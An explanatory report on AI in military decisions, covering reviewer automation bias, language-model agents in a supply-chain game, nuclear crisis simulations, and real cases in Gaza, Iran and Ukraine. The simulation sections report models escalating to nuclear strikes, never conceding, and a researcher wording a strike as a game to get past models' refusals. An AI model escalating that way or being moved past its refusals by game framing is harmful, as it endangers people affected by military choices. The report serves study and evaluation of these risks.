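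Reviewers may also tire, checking the first hundred cases properly and the last hundred hardly at all. The cadets typically finished their survey in 12 minutes, and the Australian sessions lasted about 20. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say that their cadets were not tired and that some felt no urgency. In the prescribing study, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks increased automation bias, which is some evidence against workload as an explanation, though the study did not reproduce months of night shifts in a war.

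Orders could produce the same behaviour without any bias. If commanders tell reviewers to approve every target above a certain score, a reviewer who does so is following policy. Kahn and colleagues make this point about military procedures in general, and suggest that reports about Lavender reflect the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. According to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, Israeli veterans quoted by Haaretz described much looser rules for strikes after October 2023 and untrained reservists working in the targeting directorate. Looser rules would lead reviewers to approve more targets, whether software or people had found them.

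The experiments may also miss part of the problem. Kahn and colleagues measured how often people followed wrong advice (errors of commission), but not how often they missed what the machine failed to flag (errors of omission), because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. The prescribing study found both kinds of error. Participants missed dangerous prescriptions when the software gave no alert, although correct alerts greatly reduced errors. In targeting, a reviewer might correctly reject a doubtful identification but fail to ask who else is in the building because no warning appeared.

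The evidence comes from participants in experiments and from former soldiers who spoke to journalists. The participants know that researchers are watching, and nobody dies if they take too long. The soldiers may have seen unusually bad practice. Neither group's evidence can show how often reviewers in an ordinary targeting unit approve a mistake.

Of these explanations, omission has direct experimental support, but only from medicine. Orders would be the simplest explanation for the reports. Volume and fatigue are plausible, but none of the military experiments tested them. The machine's accuracy probably matters too, because reviewers have less reason to check a system that is usually right. The West Point and Australian cadets, by contrast, had a machine that was wrong half the time.

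### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would have trained targeting staff use a realistic replica of the software for full shifts over several weeks. The researchers would plant mistaken recommendations that a careful reviewer could detect from separate evidence, such as video that contradicts the software. They would also leave out some warnings, for instance about a school next to a correctly identified target. Some reviewers would receive the same recommendations from a human analyst.

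The researchers would then vary the conditions at random, changing one at a time as well as in combination.

| Possible cause | What the researchers would change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate machine | 1% or 20% of recommendations are wrong | Reviewers approve a larger share of the mistakes when mistakes are rare |
| Volume | 20 seconds or five minutes per case | They approve more mistakes at 20 seconds, even early in a shift |
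| Fatigue | The same cases early or late in a shift | They approve more mistakes late, at the same pace |
| Orders | "Approve unless you see a clear fault" or "reject unless you can confirm it" | They approve more mistakes under the first order, whoever proposed the target |
| Omission | Leave out a warning, or include it | They notice the school only when the software mentions it |

The mistakes that experimenters plant in machine advice should be hardest to spot in the most difficult cases. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment on avoiding collisions between ships, made its simulated automation err more often as the problems got harder, because real automation plausibly does the same. If the simulated automation failed mainly on easy cases, reviewers would seem better at catching mistakes than they are.

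Short surveys cannot measure how well reviewers catch the mistakes of a machine that is rarely wrong. If 1% of recommendations are mistaken, 50 reviewers who judge ten cases each will see about five mistakes in total. If they judge 200 cases each, they will see about 100. If one such group approved 20% of the mistakes and another approved 40%, the difference would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. In practice, researchers would need more than 50 reviewers per group, because one careless person can account for many of the wrong approvals.

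Armies that already use these systems could check their own logs for signs of reviewer fatigue. If reviewers take less time and reject fewer targets towards the end of each shift, while the mix of targets stays the same, fatigue is a likely cause. But an army cannot tell from its logs which approvals were mistakes, so it would still have to plant some known errors and remove them before anyone could act on them.

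## Simulations that put AI models in charge

Some researchers let AI models run a simulated supply chain or war without a human reviewer. They can restart the same situation 30 times, which is impossible with a real crisis, and see whether a model makes the same choices each time. Most of the models are general-purpose language models of the kind behind chatbots, unlike Alibaba's purpose-built stock network.

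### Four firms that sell beer

Management teachers have used the Beer Game since the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they decide how much beer to order from the next firm up the chain, except the factory, which decides how much to brew. Firms pay for unsold stock and for orders they cannot fill yet. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The players may not talk to each other, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive, so many players forget about beer already on its way and order too much.

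The result is usually the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from retailer to factory. Suppose customers go from buying 100 cases a week to buying 110. Each firm keeps one week's worth of stock, based on the latest order it received, so when orders rise it replaces what it sold and also adds to its stock. For simplicity, orders in this example travel up the whole chain in the same week.

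| | Before | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Retailer orders | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| Distributor orders | 100 | 180 | 60 |
| Factory brews | 100 | 260 | 0 |

The retailer orders 110 cases to replace what it sold and 10 to enlarge its stock. The wholesaler sees only that orders have risen by 20, and orders another 20 on top of that. By the time the change reaches the factory, a 10% rise in sales has become a 160% rise in brewing, followed by a week with no brewing. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), a simulation with AI agents, suggests that the effect comes from friction between agents that think ahead to different degrees. Such friction may add to the effect, but the effect also appears in the table, where all four firms follow the same rule.

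### Lower costs, but not every time

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language models. Their best set-up used Qwen-3 4B, a small model, with a carefully worded prompt, a budget limit and shared information about customer demand. It cut average costs by up to 80% compared with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. Earlier research found that students do about as well at the game as experienced managers. Most of the saving came from the model itself, whose costs were 77% lower than the students' even without the careful prompt, budget limit or shared information. Older models' costs were roughly double the students'.

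The researchers then ran each model 30 times on the same 25-week game, with the same customers and instructions. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

| Set-up | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Variation between games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
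| Qwen-3 4B with a budget limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B with further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than twice its average. Qwen-3 4B's costs also varied a good deal, but even its worst game was much cheaper than the students' average, which the 77% saving implies was about 6,900. A company that cared only about total cost would still choose Qwen-3 4B, but a factory manager might not if that meant hiring staff for one week's order and sending them home the next.

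Long and colleagues call the pattern behind these differences the "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect is about how much orders swing from week to week within one game. The agent bullwhip is about how much the order for a given week differs from one run of the game to another. If $q_{k,t}$ is the order that firm $k$ places in week $t$, and $\operatorname{Var}_r$ is the variance across runs, the differences grow upstream when

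$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_r(q_{k,t})}{\operatorname{Var}_r(q_{k-1,t})} > 1$$

and grow over time when

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_r(q_{k,t+1})}{\operatorname{Var}_r(q_{k,t})} > 1$$

For example, suppose that in week 15 of three runs the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases and the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The variances are 1 and 16, so the first ratio is 16.

With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed widely, and more so as the weeks passed. This also happened when the researchers kept customer demand at four cases every week, so the differences must have come from the agents. An unusual order in week 3 changes how much stock the firms have in week 5, which changes the models' inputs and their next orders.

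### Voting, training and budgets

To make the games more consistent, Long and colleagues asked the model for each order 10 times, and then 100 times, and used its most common answer, but the games differed about as much as before. They explain that the models have no stable ordering policy. A model that overreacts to unfilled orders, or ignores beer in transit, will make the same mistake in most of its 100 answers.

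This explains why the orders were bad, but it doesn't explain as well why they differed from game to game. If the vote always picked the same bad order, every game would be the same, but some votes are bound to be close. Four firms make 100 decisions over 25 weeks, and if each vote had a 2% chance of going the other way, 87% of games would include at least one vote that did ($1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$). From then on, the firms would have different stock and the models would be answering different questions. In their mathematical analysis, Long and colleagues similarly find that voting helps only if it brings the leftover variation very close to zero.

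Further training worked much better. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play batches of games with randomly generated demand, compared the costs that followed each decision, and adjusted the model's parameters to make the cheaper decisions more likely. When they then tested it on the standard game, its average cost fell by 40%, its worst cost fell by more than half, and no firm ordered 100 or more cases in a week.

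This training depended on one shared model learning from all four positions. When the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. This is a serious obstacle because the firms in a real supply chain are often separate companies that may not want to show each other their costs.

A budget limit needs no training and is a kind of interlock, because it blocks panic orders whatever their cause. Long and colleagues capped the agents' total spending at twice total customer demand, which cut the variation between Qwen-3 4B's games by about half and its highest cost by 45%. Average costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, the paper reports the average saving as 3% in one place and 22% in another, without explaining the difference.

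The limit is hard to choose because nobody in a real supply chain knows total demand in advance. A limit of twice the usual demand for infant formula would stop panic buying in a normal year, but if a rival's factory closed and demand tripled, the same limit would block orders that people needed.

Giving the agents more information had mixed results. Sharing current customer demand cut costs for every model, by between 7% and 38%. But when the researchers added five weeks of history and an analysis of it, the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Data on inventory and shipments in transit gave little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse. By contrast, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which reruns a well-known human experiment with language models, reports that sharing inventory information reduced but did not eliminate the bullwhip effect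 among the original human players. A company therefore cannot assume that a dashboard that helps its planners will also help an AI agent.

Average cost is a poor summary of these results. *AIM-Bench* (2025), another test of language models as stock managers, also measures how often they run out of stock, how quickly their stock turns over and how much more orders vary from one firm to the next along the supply chain.

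### Nuclear weapons in 20 games out of 21

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set language models against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, each choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

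In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets such as troops or bases. In the one exception, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond hints about nuclear weapons. The table shows how far each model escalated, as a share of its 14 appearances (a game against itself counts as two appearances).

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
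|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 never did. To simulate accidents, the game gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and this rule turned two of GPT-5.2's lesser actions into all-out war. The rule could also have turned some threats into tactical strikes, so the 95% may include a few accidents.

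No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, even when it was losing badly. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender.

The models mostly cited reputation and timing to justify their actions. Claude wrote that backing down would invite challenges around the world when it played a declining power, and that the opportunity might not come again when it played a rising one. It described one limited nuclear strike as a way to show that "conventional defeat will not be accepted passively". GPT-5.2 stressed that its strikes would hit only military targets and avoid population centres, while Gemini explicitly threatened to attack cities. The models wrote these reasons before choosing their actions, but the experiments with planted hints showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer.

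Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models are "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". The game's rules often made a tactical nuclear strike a good move. Whichever side took the more severe action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A threat to destroy cities counted for much less until someone had used a tactical weapon. In one scenario, both sides were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered".

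The most useful result for anyone testing such models is that GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in scenarios with a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. Payne suspects that safety training made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. The scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening stories, including a plot to overthrow the government, so he cannot separate the effects of the deadline and the story. Either way, a tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have considered the model restrained.

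### Whether people would have done the same

Payne's simulations had no human group playing by the same rules, so nobody can tell how unusual the models' choices were. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but leaders in crises since then were risking real cities. People playing for territory on a screen might have used nuclear weapons too.

An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then had to respond after learning that it had misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. The study also gave the crisis to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and asked each model to simulate a team of experts.

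GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The results are more mixed than Payne's summary of the study, which is that the models were significantly more aggressive than people. All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, which is a cautious choice, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. The models chose more aggressive actions when they had to write out a discussion between the team members before deciding. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this brought their aggression closer to that of the human teams.

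The clearest differences were in how the models reached their decisions. The simulated experts made short statements and rarely disagreed. Describing all of them as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change what they did. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese ships.

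People also seemed less likely than the models to turn aggressive. After a conciliatory first move, 65% of the human teams did so in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. There were only 48 human teams, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger.

This is some of the best evidence on whether AI makes decisions no human would make, but it supports only a weaker claim, that models make some human decisions at unusual rates. It could hardly have supported the stronger claim, because people wrote the list of 21 actions, as Payne wrote his list of 30, and the models could not choose anything else. The models were also trying to imitate experts, and might have acted differently if asked for their own recommendation.

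### One sentence in the prompt

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) put nine models in charge of a country that could destroy a rival that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt told the model to win, and launching guaranteed victory. Touchent tested whether a model would launch even when it was already winning comfortably.

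Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 12 of 30 runs with an English prompt and in no runs with a Japanese prompt. Touchent then added a sentence to the English prompt to tell the model which language to reason in.

| Prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6, already winning | Launched |
|---|---|
| English | 40% |
| English, with an instruction to reason in English | 93% |
| English, with an instruction to reason in Japanese | 37% |
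| Japanese | 0% |
| Japanese, with an instruction to reason in Japanese | 7% |

An instruction to reason in English more than doubled the launch rate, an effect few operators would expect from such a harmless-looking instruction. Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries stronger associations with the victims of nuclear weapons. In the English runs without the extra instruction, the model launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning included moral terms and in 11 of the other 17. But it produced the reasoning and the decision together, so this does not prove that the moral language prevented launches. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

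Models' recommendations also depend on which country they are advising. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 76 crisis scenarios and gave them to eight models as multiple-choice questions, varying which real nuclear power the models advised in each. Seven of the eight recommended nuclear threats or strikes most often when the country was North Korea. This may reflect a sensible reading of how North Korea would act or a stereotype, and the researchers acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish between the two. When they asked the same question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time.

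### How rare choices add up

The models in that benchmark seem far more restrained than Payne's. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a strike most often, in 1.9% of its answers. It also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%, so someone who looked only at its typical answer would have picked it as the safest of the eight.

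Part of the gap between the two studies comes from counting answers in one and whole games in the other. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players, so each had about 31 decisions. If every decision had a 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, 45% of games would include at least one:

$$1 - 0.981^{31} \approx 0.45$$

In a crisis, one strike makes another more likely, so decisions are not independent. The rest of the gap is probably because Payne's scoring rewarded escalation, whereas Jensen's models had nothing to win.

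*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), one of the first studies of this kind, had eight copies of a model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. When the game began with no conflict, the countries run by GPT-3.5 launched 1.2 nuclear attacks per game on average. These made up only 0.21% of their actions, because the eight countries together took nearly 600 actions in a game.

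GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 made no nuclear attacks in 30 games each, but 30 games are too few to rule out an attack rate of one game in ten. Safety training seems to have made a large difference. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, and one explanation it generated was "We have it! Let's use it."

All five models built up their armed forces, even though they could have chosen to disarm, which improved a country's political stability. Escalation often came suddenly. In some games, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn. The researchers found no reliable pattern that predicted escalation, so a supervisor would have had little warning of it even after 13 quiet days.

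### What the simulations leave out

No simulation has real stakes, and it is hard to know how much this affects the models' choices. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A model could therefore launch in nearly every game and still refuse to recommend a real strike. It could also comply with a real request if an officer worded it like a game.

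The information in these simulations is also much too accurate. Every stock count in the Beer Game is correct, and Payne's models saw both sides' military strength as exact percentages. The main source of confusion in Payne's games was the accident rule, which kept players from knowing whether the other side had escalated on purpose. In the real accidents, people in Ohio relied on alarms that had stopped working, and people in Iraq acted on a mislabeled radar track. Researchers could easily add faults like these. They could give the retailer a nine-day-old warehouse count. They could also show a model what Petrov saw, five incoming missiles on satellite and nothing on ground radar, and record whether it checks one against the other.

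In most of these tests, no person has to approve the model's decisions. Armed forces are more likely to have a model draw up options for an officer than to let it give orders. A 2% rate of extreme proposals would matter less if the officer reliably rejected them, but the experiments on reviewers give only a rough idea of how often officers would do so.

AI companies have since released stronger models than any of these, and the old results are a poor guide to how the new models behave. Upgrading from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs in the Beer Game by 70%, but GPT-4o matched the national security experts on fewer actions than the older GPT-3.5 did. Payne, Rivera and Lamparth have published their code, so an army or a ministry could run the same crises on a new model before adopting it, and again after each update.

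## AI in targeting, intelligence and drones in current wars

Evidence from real wars is much harder to check than evidence from simulations. Most public knowledge of AI in the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine comes from journalists, who rely heavily on anonymous sources. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn that without privileged access it is hard to tell what part such software played in a particular attack.

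### Gaza and the choice of a cut-off

Lavender is Israeli software for finding suspected militants. Much of what the public knows about it comes from an April 2024 article in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, which quoted six unnamed intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he approved targets in about 20 seconds and used that time mainly to check that the target was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, summarizes the article as claiming that people acted as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

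The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides therefore agree that the software exists and that analysts consulted it, but they disagree about whether its output served as a target list and how carefully anyone checked it.

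The officers said the 10% figure came from checking several hundred names by hand. If the checkers looked at 300 names and found 30 mistakes, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 14%. But that range applies only to the cut-off score in use at the time, and the officers said the cut-off changed. Suppose 30,000 people in a population of two million are militants.

| Cut-off score | Militants marked | Civilians marked | Share of marked people who are civilians |
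|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15,000 | 400 | 3% |
| Middle | 24,000 | 3,000 | 11% |
| Low | 28,500 | 19,700 | 41% |

The software is the same in every row, and a commander chooses the cut-off. Lowering it from the middle row's value to the bottom row's finds 4,500 more militants but also marks 16,700 more civilians.

This fits Kahn and colleagues' suggestion that the reports about Lavender reflect how much certainty commanders demanded. The officers in the original article also said that commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If so, much of the harm came from numbers that people chose and could understand.

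If reviewers did spend only 20 seconds on each name, the army could still have chosen a slower check. Reviewing 37,000 names at that pace takes about 206 hours. At five minutes each it takes about 3,080 hours, which 20 reviewers working eight hours a day could finish in about 19 days. Even five minutes may be too short to establish who somebody is.

Opacity would still have mattered, because an officer who sees only that a man scored above the cut-off cannot tell which one name in ten is wrong.

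### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The physical evidence points clearly to the United States. Just Security describes missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, which no other country in the war is known to use, and video of a Tomahawk striking the naval base next door that day. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports NPR's confirmation that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry also found the United States responsible. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and his government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

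The number of deaths is less certain. Reporters from Drop Site News counted at least 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

The base belonged to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the school's site had once been part of it. Satellite images, together with the accounts of officials who spoke to American reporters, give this history:

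| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building stands inside the base's compound |
| By 2016 | A fence separates it from the base, and it has its own entrance |
| 2018 | Images show bright paint and a football field |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in a software tool that has no link to the main target database |
| February 2026 | The database still lists the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and US forces strike it |

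The images are public. The evidence for the 2019 note comes from unnamed officials, though several news organisations have reported it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, explains why the note had no effect. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and its automated replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

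Reports differ on how old the intelligence was. The Free Press Journal, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, says targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images of that age would date from about 2019, when the football field was already there. Either the images were older, or they did show a school and nobody recognised it. CNN's sources said much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was over ten years old, which supports the first explanation.

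People briefed on the inquiry described the next steps to The New York Times (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency sent US Central Command, which ran the war, an entry for the site with a code that labelled the school building as military. Officers at Central Command used the entry to create the coordinates for the strike. They were supposed to check old entries against newer satellite images, and investigators did not yet know why nobody had.

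### Competing explanations

Officials told the Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the mistake looked like ordinary human error. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the same view from former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The base was a fixed target on a list that analysts had built over decades, so nobody needed AI to find it. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, because an internet search would have turned up the school and image-comparison software could have flagged the new walls.

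In July, CNN's reporting shifted the blame from analysts to commanders. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) says three people told the network that senior officers had approved strikes despite alerts in the Pentagon's targeting platform to re-verify old records. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites unchecked. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* adds that two of the sources cited "expediency" as the reason. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this.

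Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at Central Command had trusted the Maven Smart System too much, expecting it to detect old or contradictory intelligence. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data on one screen and helps officers choose targets and weapons. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

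| Account | What went wrong | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, March | Analysts missed the changes or did not record them | Former officers and unnamed people familiar with the campaign |
| CNN, July | Commanders set aside alerts about old records | Three unnamed people |
| Bloomberg | Staff expected Maven to catch old records | Unnamed officials familiar with the inquiry |
| Palantir | Checking the data was not its job | A company spokesperson |

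All four could be true: the analysts' entry was wrong, the alerts flagged it as old, commanders went ahead, and some of their staff assumed that Maven had checked it. But CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts do not explain how staff could assume this despite the alerts. If the targeting platform warned that records were out of date, staff had some reason to expect software to warn them. The alerts may have stayed in the older databases and never reached the Maven screen, or different people may have seen each system. The public reports do not show which happened, so it is unclear whether the remedy is a better display or stricter commanders.

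Reports also conflict about what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that it helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could use the combined system to generate lists of targets and rank them. The disagreement matters less for Minab because the site was in the database long before Claude existed.

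The Pentagon had also lost staff who might have noticed the school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts. No such specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The rules required neither that review nor "target vetting", a separate check on the accuracy of the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping target vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command vetted the target.

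### How far opacity was the cause

If the planners had used a readable rule instead of Maven, such as "list every site labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility and strike those nearest the Strait of Hormuz first", the school would probably still have been on the list, though anyone could have explained why. In 1999, planners without such software bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

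No public evidence suggests that anyone attacked the school because they could not follow a learned model's reasoning. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff misunderstood which checks Maven made. An hour of training or a line of text on the screen could have corrected that, but nobody can explain a neural network's choice so easily.

AI contributed more clearly through speed. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven let staff do in minutes what had taken hours. If one old record in 500 conceals a civilian building and nobody checks, the chance of hitting at least one such building is 18% over 100 strikes and 86% over 1,000. But software alone did not set that pace. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste makes less sense when a country strikes planned targets in a war it chose to start than when it responds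 to an attack.

This judgement could change if the Pentagon publishes its inquiry. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that an independent officer submitted findings to Central Command in April, and that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. One US official told him the inquiry was meant to replace that review. In October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The computer logs could show what Maven displayed about the site and who opened the record.

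A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, Hindustan Times reports, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission could reach that finding without establishing what Maven had done, because the attacker must verify a target whatever software it uses.

After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. These could have caught the Minab entry, particularly if they can read the database that held the 2019 note. But if CNN's sources are right, the commanders already had warnings and dismissed them. A hurried officer can click away a warning, whereas an interlock would withhold the coordinates of any fixed site until somebody had entered the date of a recent image and confirmed what it showed. Commanders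 would resist this when a target is urgent, so the rule could exempt moving missile launchers and apply only to buildings, which will still be there after the check.

### A chatbot's reading of a ship's cargo

That spring, during the same war, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the episode for CNN in September, and Ynet gives the sequence:

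1. An analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo list into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined it with public information and classified intercepts, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related.
3. The analyst used AI again to put this finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. Commanders, who usually treat such reports as reliable, began to prepare an operation.
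5. Shortly before it was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report, found the error and called the operation off.

The account in Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* rests entirely on unnamed sources. Four said the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One said the report "almost started a war." Neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command in the Pacific, where the cargo information originated, answered CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

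The third step, putting the chatbot's answer into the standard format, caused much of the damage because it made the answer look like the work of an analyst who had weighed the sources. A cautious reader who could see that the answer came from a chatbot might have asked what it was based on. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see the source.

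Opacity played a larger part here than at Minab. Anyone could have traced the mistake in the school's entry to its source, but it may be impossible to recover a chatbot's reasons for calling a particular cargo nuclear. The analyst did not need those reasons, however, because the cargo list was available and someone who knew the materials could have read it.

Such a check matters most when the alleged finding is rare. Suppose one ship in 100,000 carries nuclear parts, and a chatbot misreads one harmless cargo list in 1,000 as showing them. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Analysts' odds are better because they look mainly at ships that are already suspicious, but a tool that is rarely wrong overall can still be wrong most of the times it reports something rare.

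People stopped this operation, which is evidence for keeping them involved, but it is unclear how they stopped it. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has said which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding. A routine rule may have made someone recheck the evidence before sending troops, in which case the safeguard worked as designed, though late. It may instead have been luck that one officer was curious enough to look. Officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before an operation, which makes luck more plausible.

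### Drones that choose what to hit

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no pilot was steering it, according to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). People had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and use its camera to pick an exact target there, most likely propane tanks.

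Reporters photographed a small Nvidia computer inside each of two recovered drones of this type, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The other evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who said that the drones had no antennas, that none in the group of about six was transmitting, and that the code on the computer listed the kinds of object it was trained to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's article, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The evidence for autonomy is good for drones of this type but somewhat weaker for that one.

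The deaths are poor evidence that AI selects the wrong people, though the headline could be read that way. People chose to attack a petrol station. The software was meant to find the tanks, but the drone hit a wall before it could. A drone that followed fixed coordinates, or one whose pilot had lost the video feed, could have hit the same wall. The case better shows how little anyone could do once the drone was on its way. It had no radio link, so nobody could have called it off if a crowd had gathered at the pumps.

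Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the drone had learned to track objects in virtual reality. This raises the problem of distribution shift. The drone may track real tanks less reliably because they may be lit differently from the simulated ones or half hidden behind a van.

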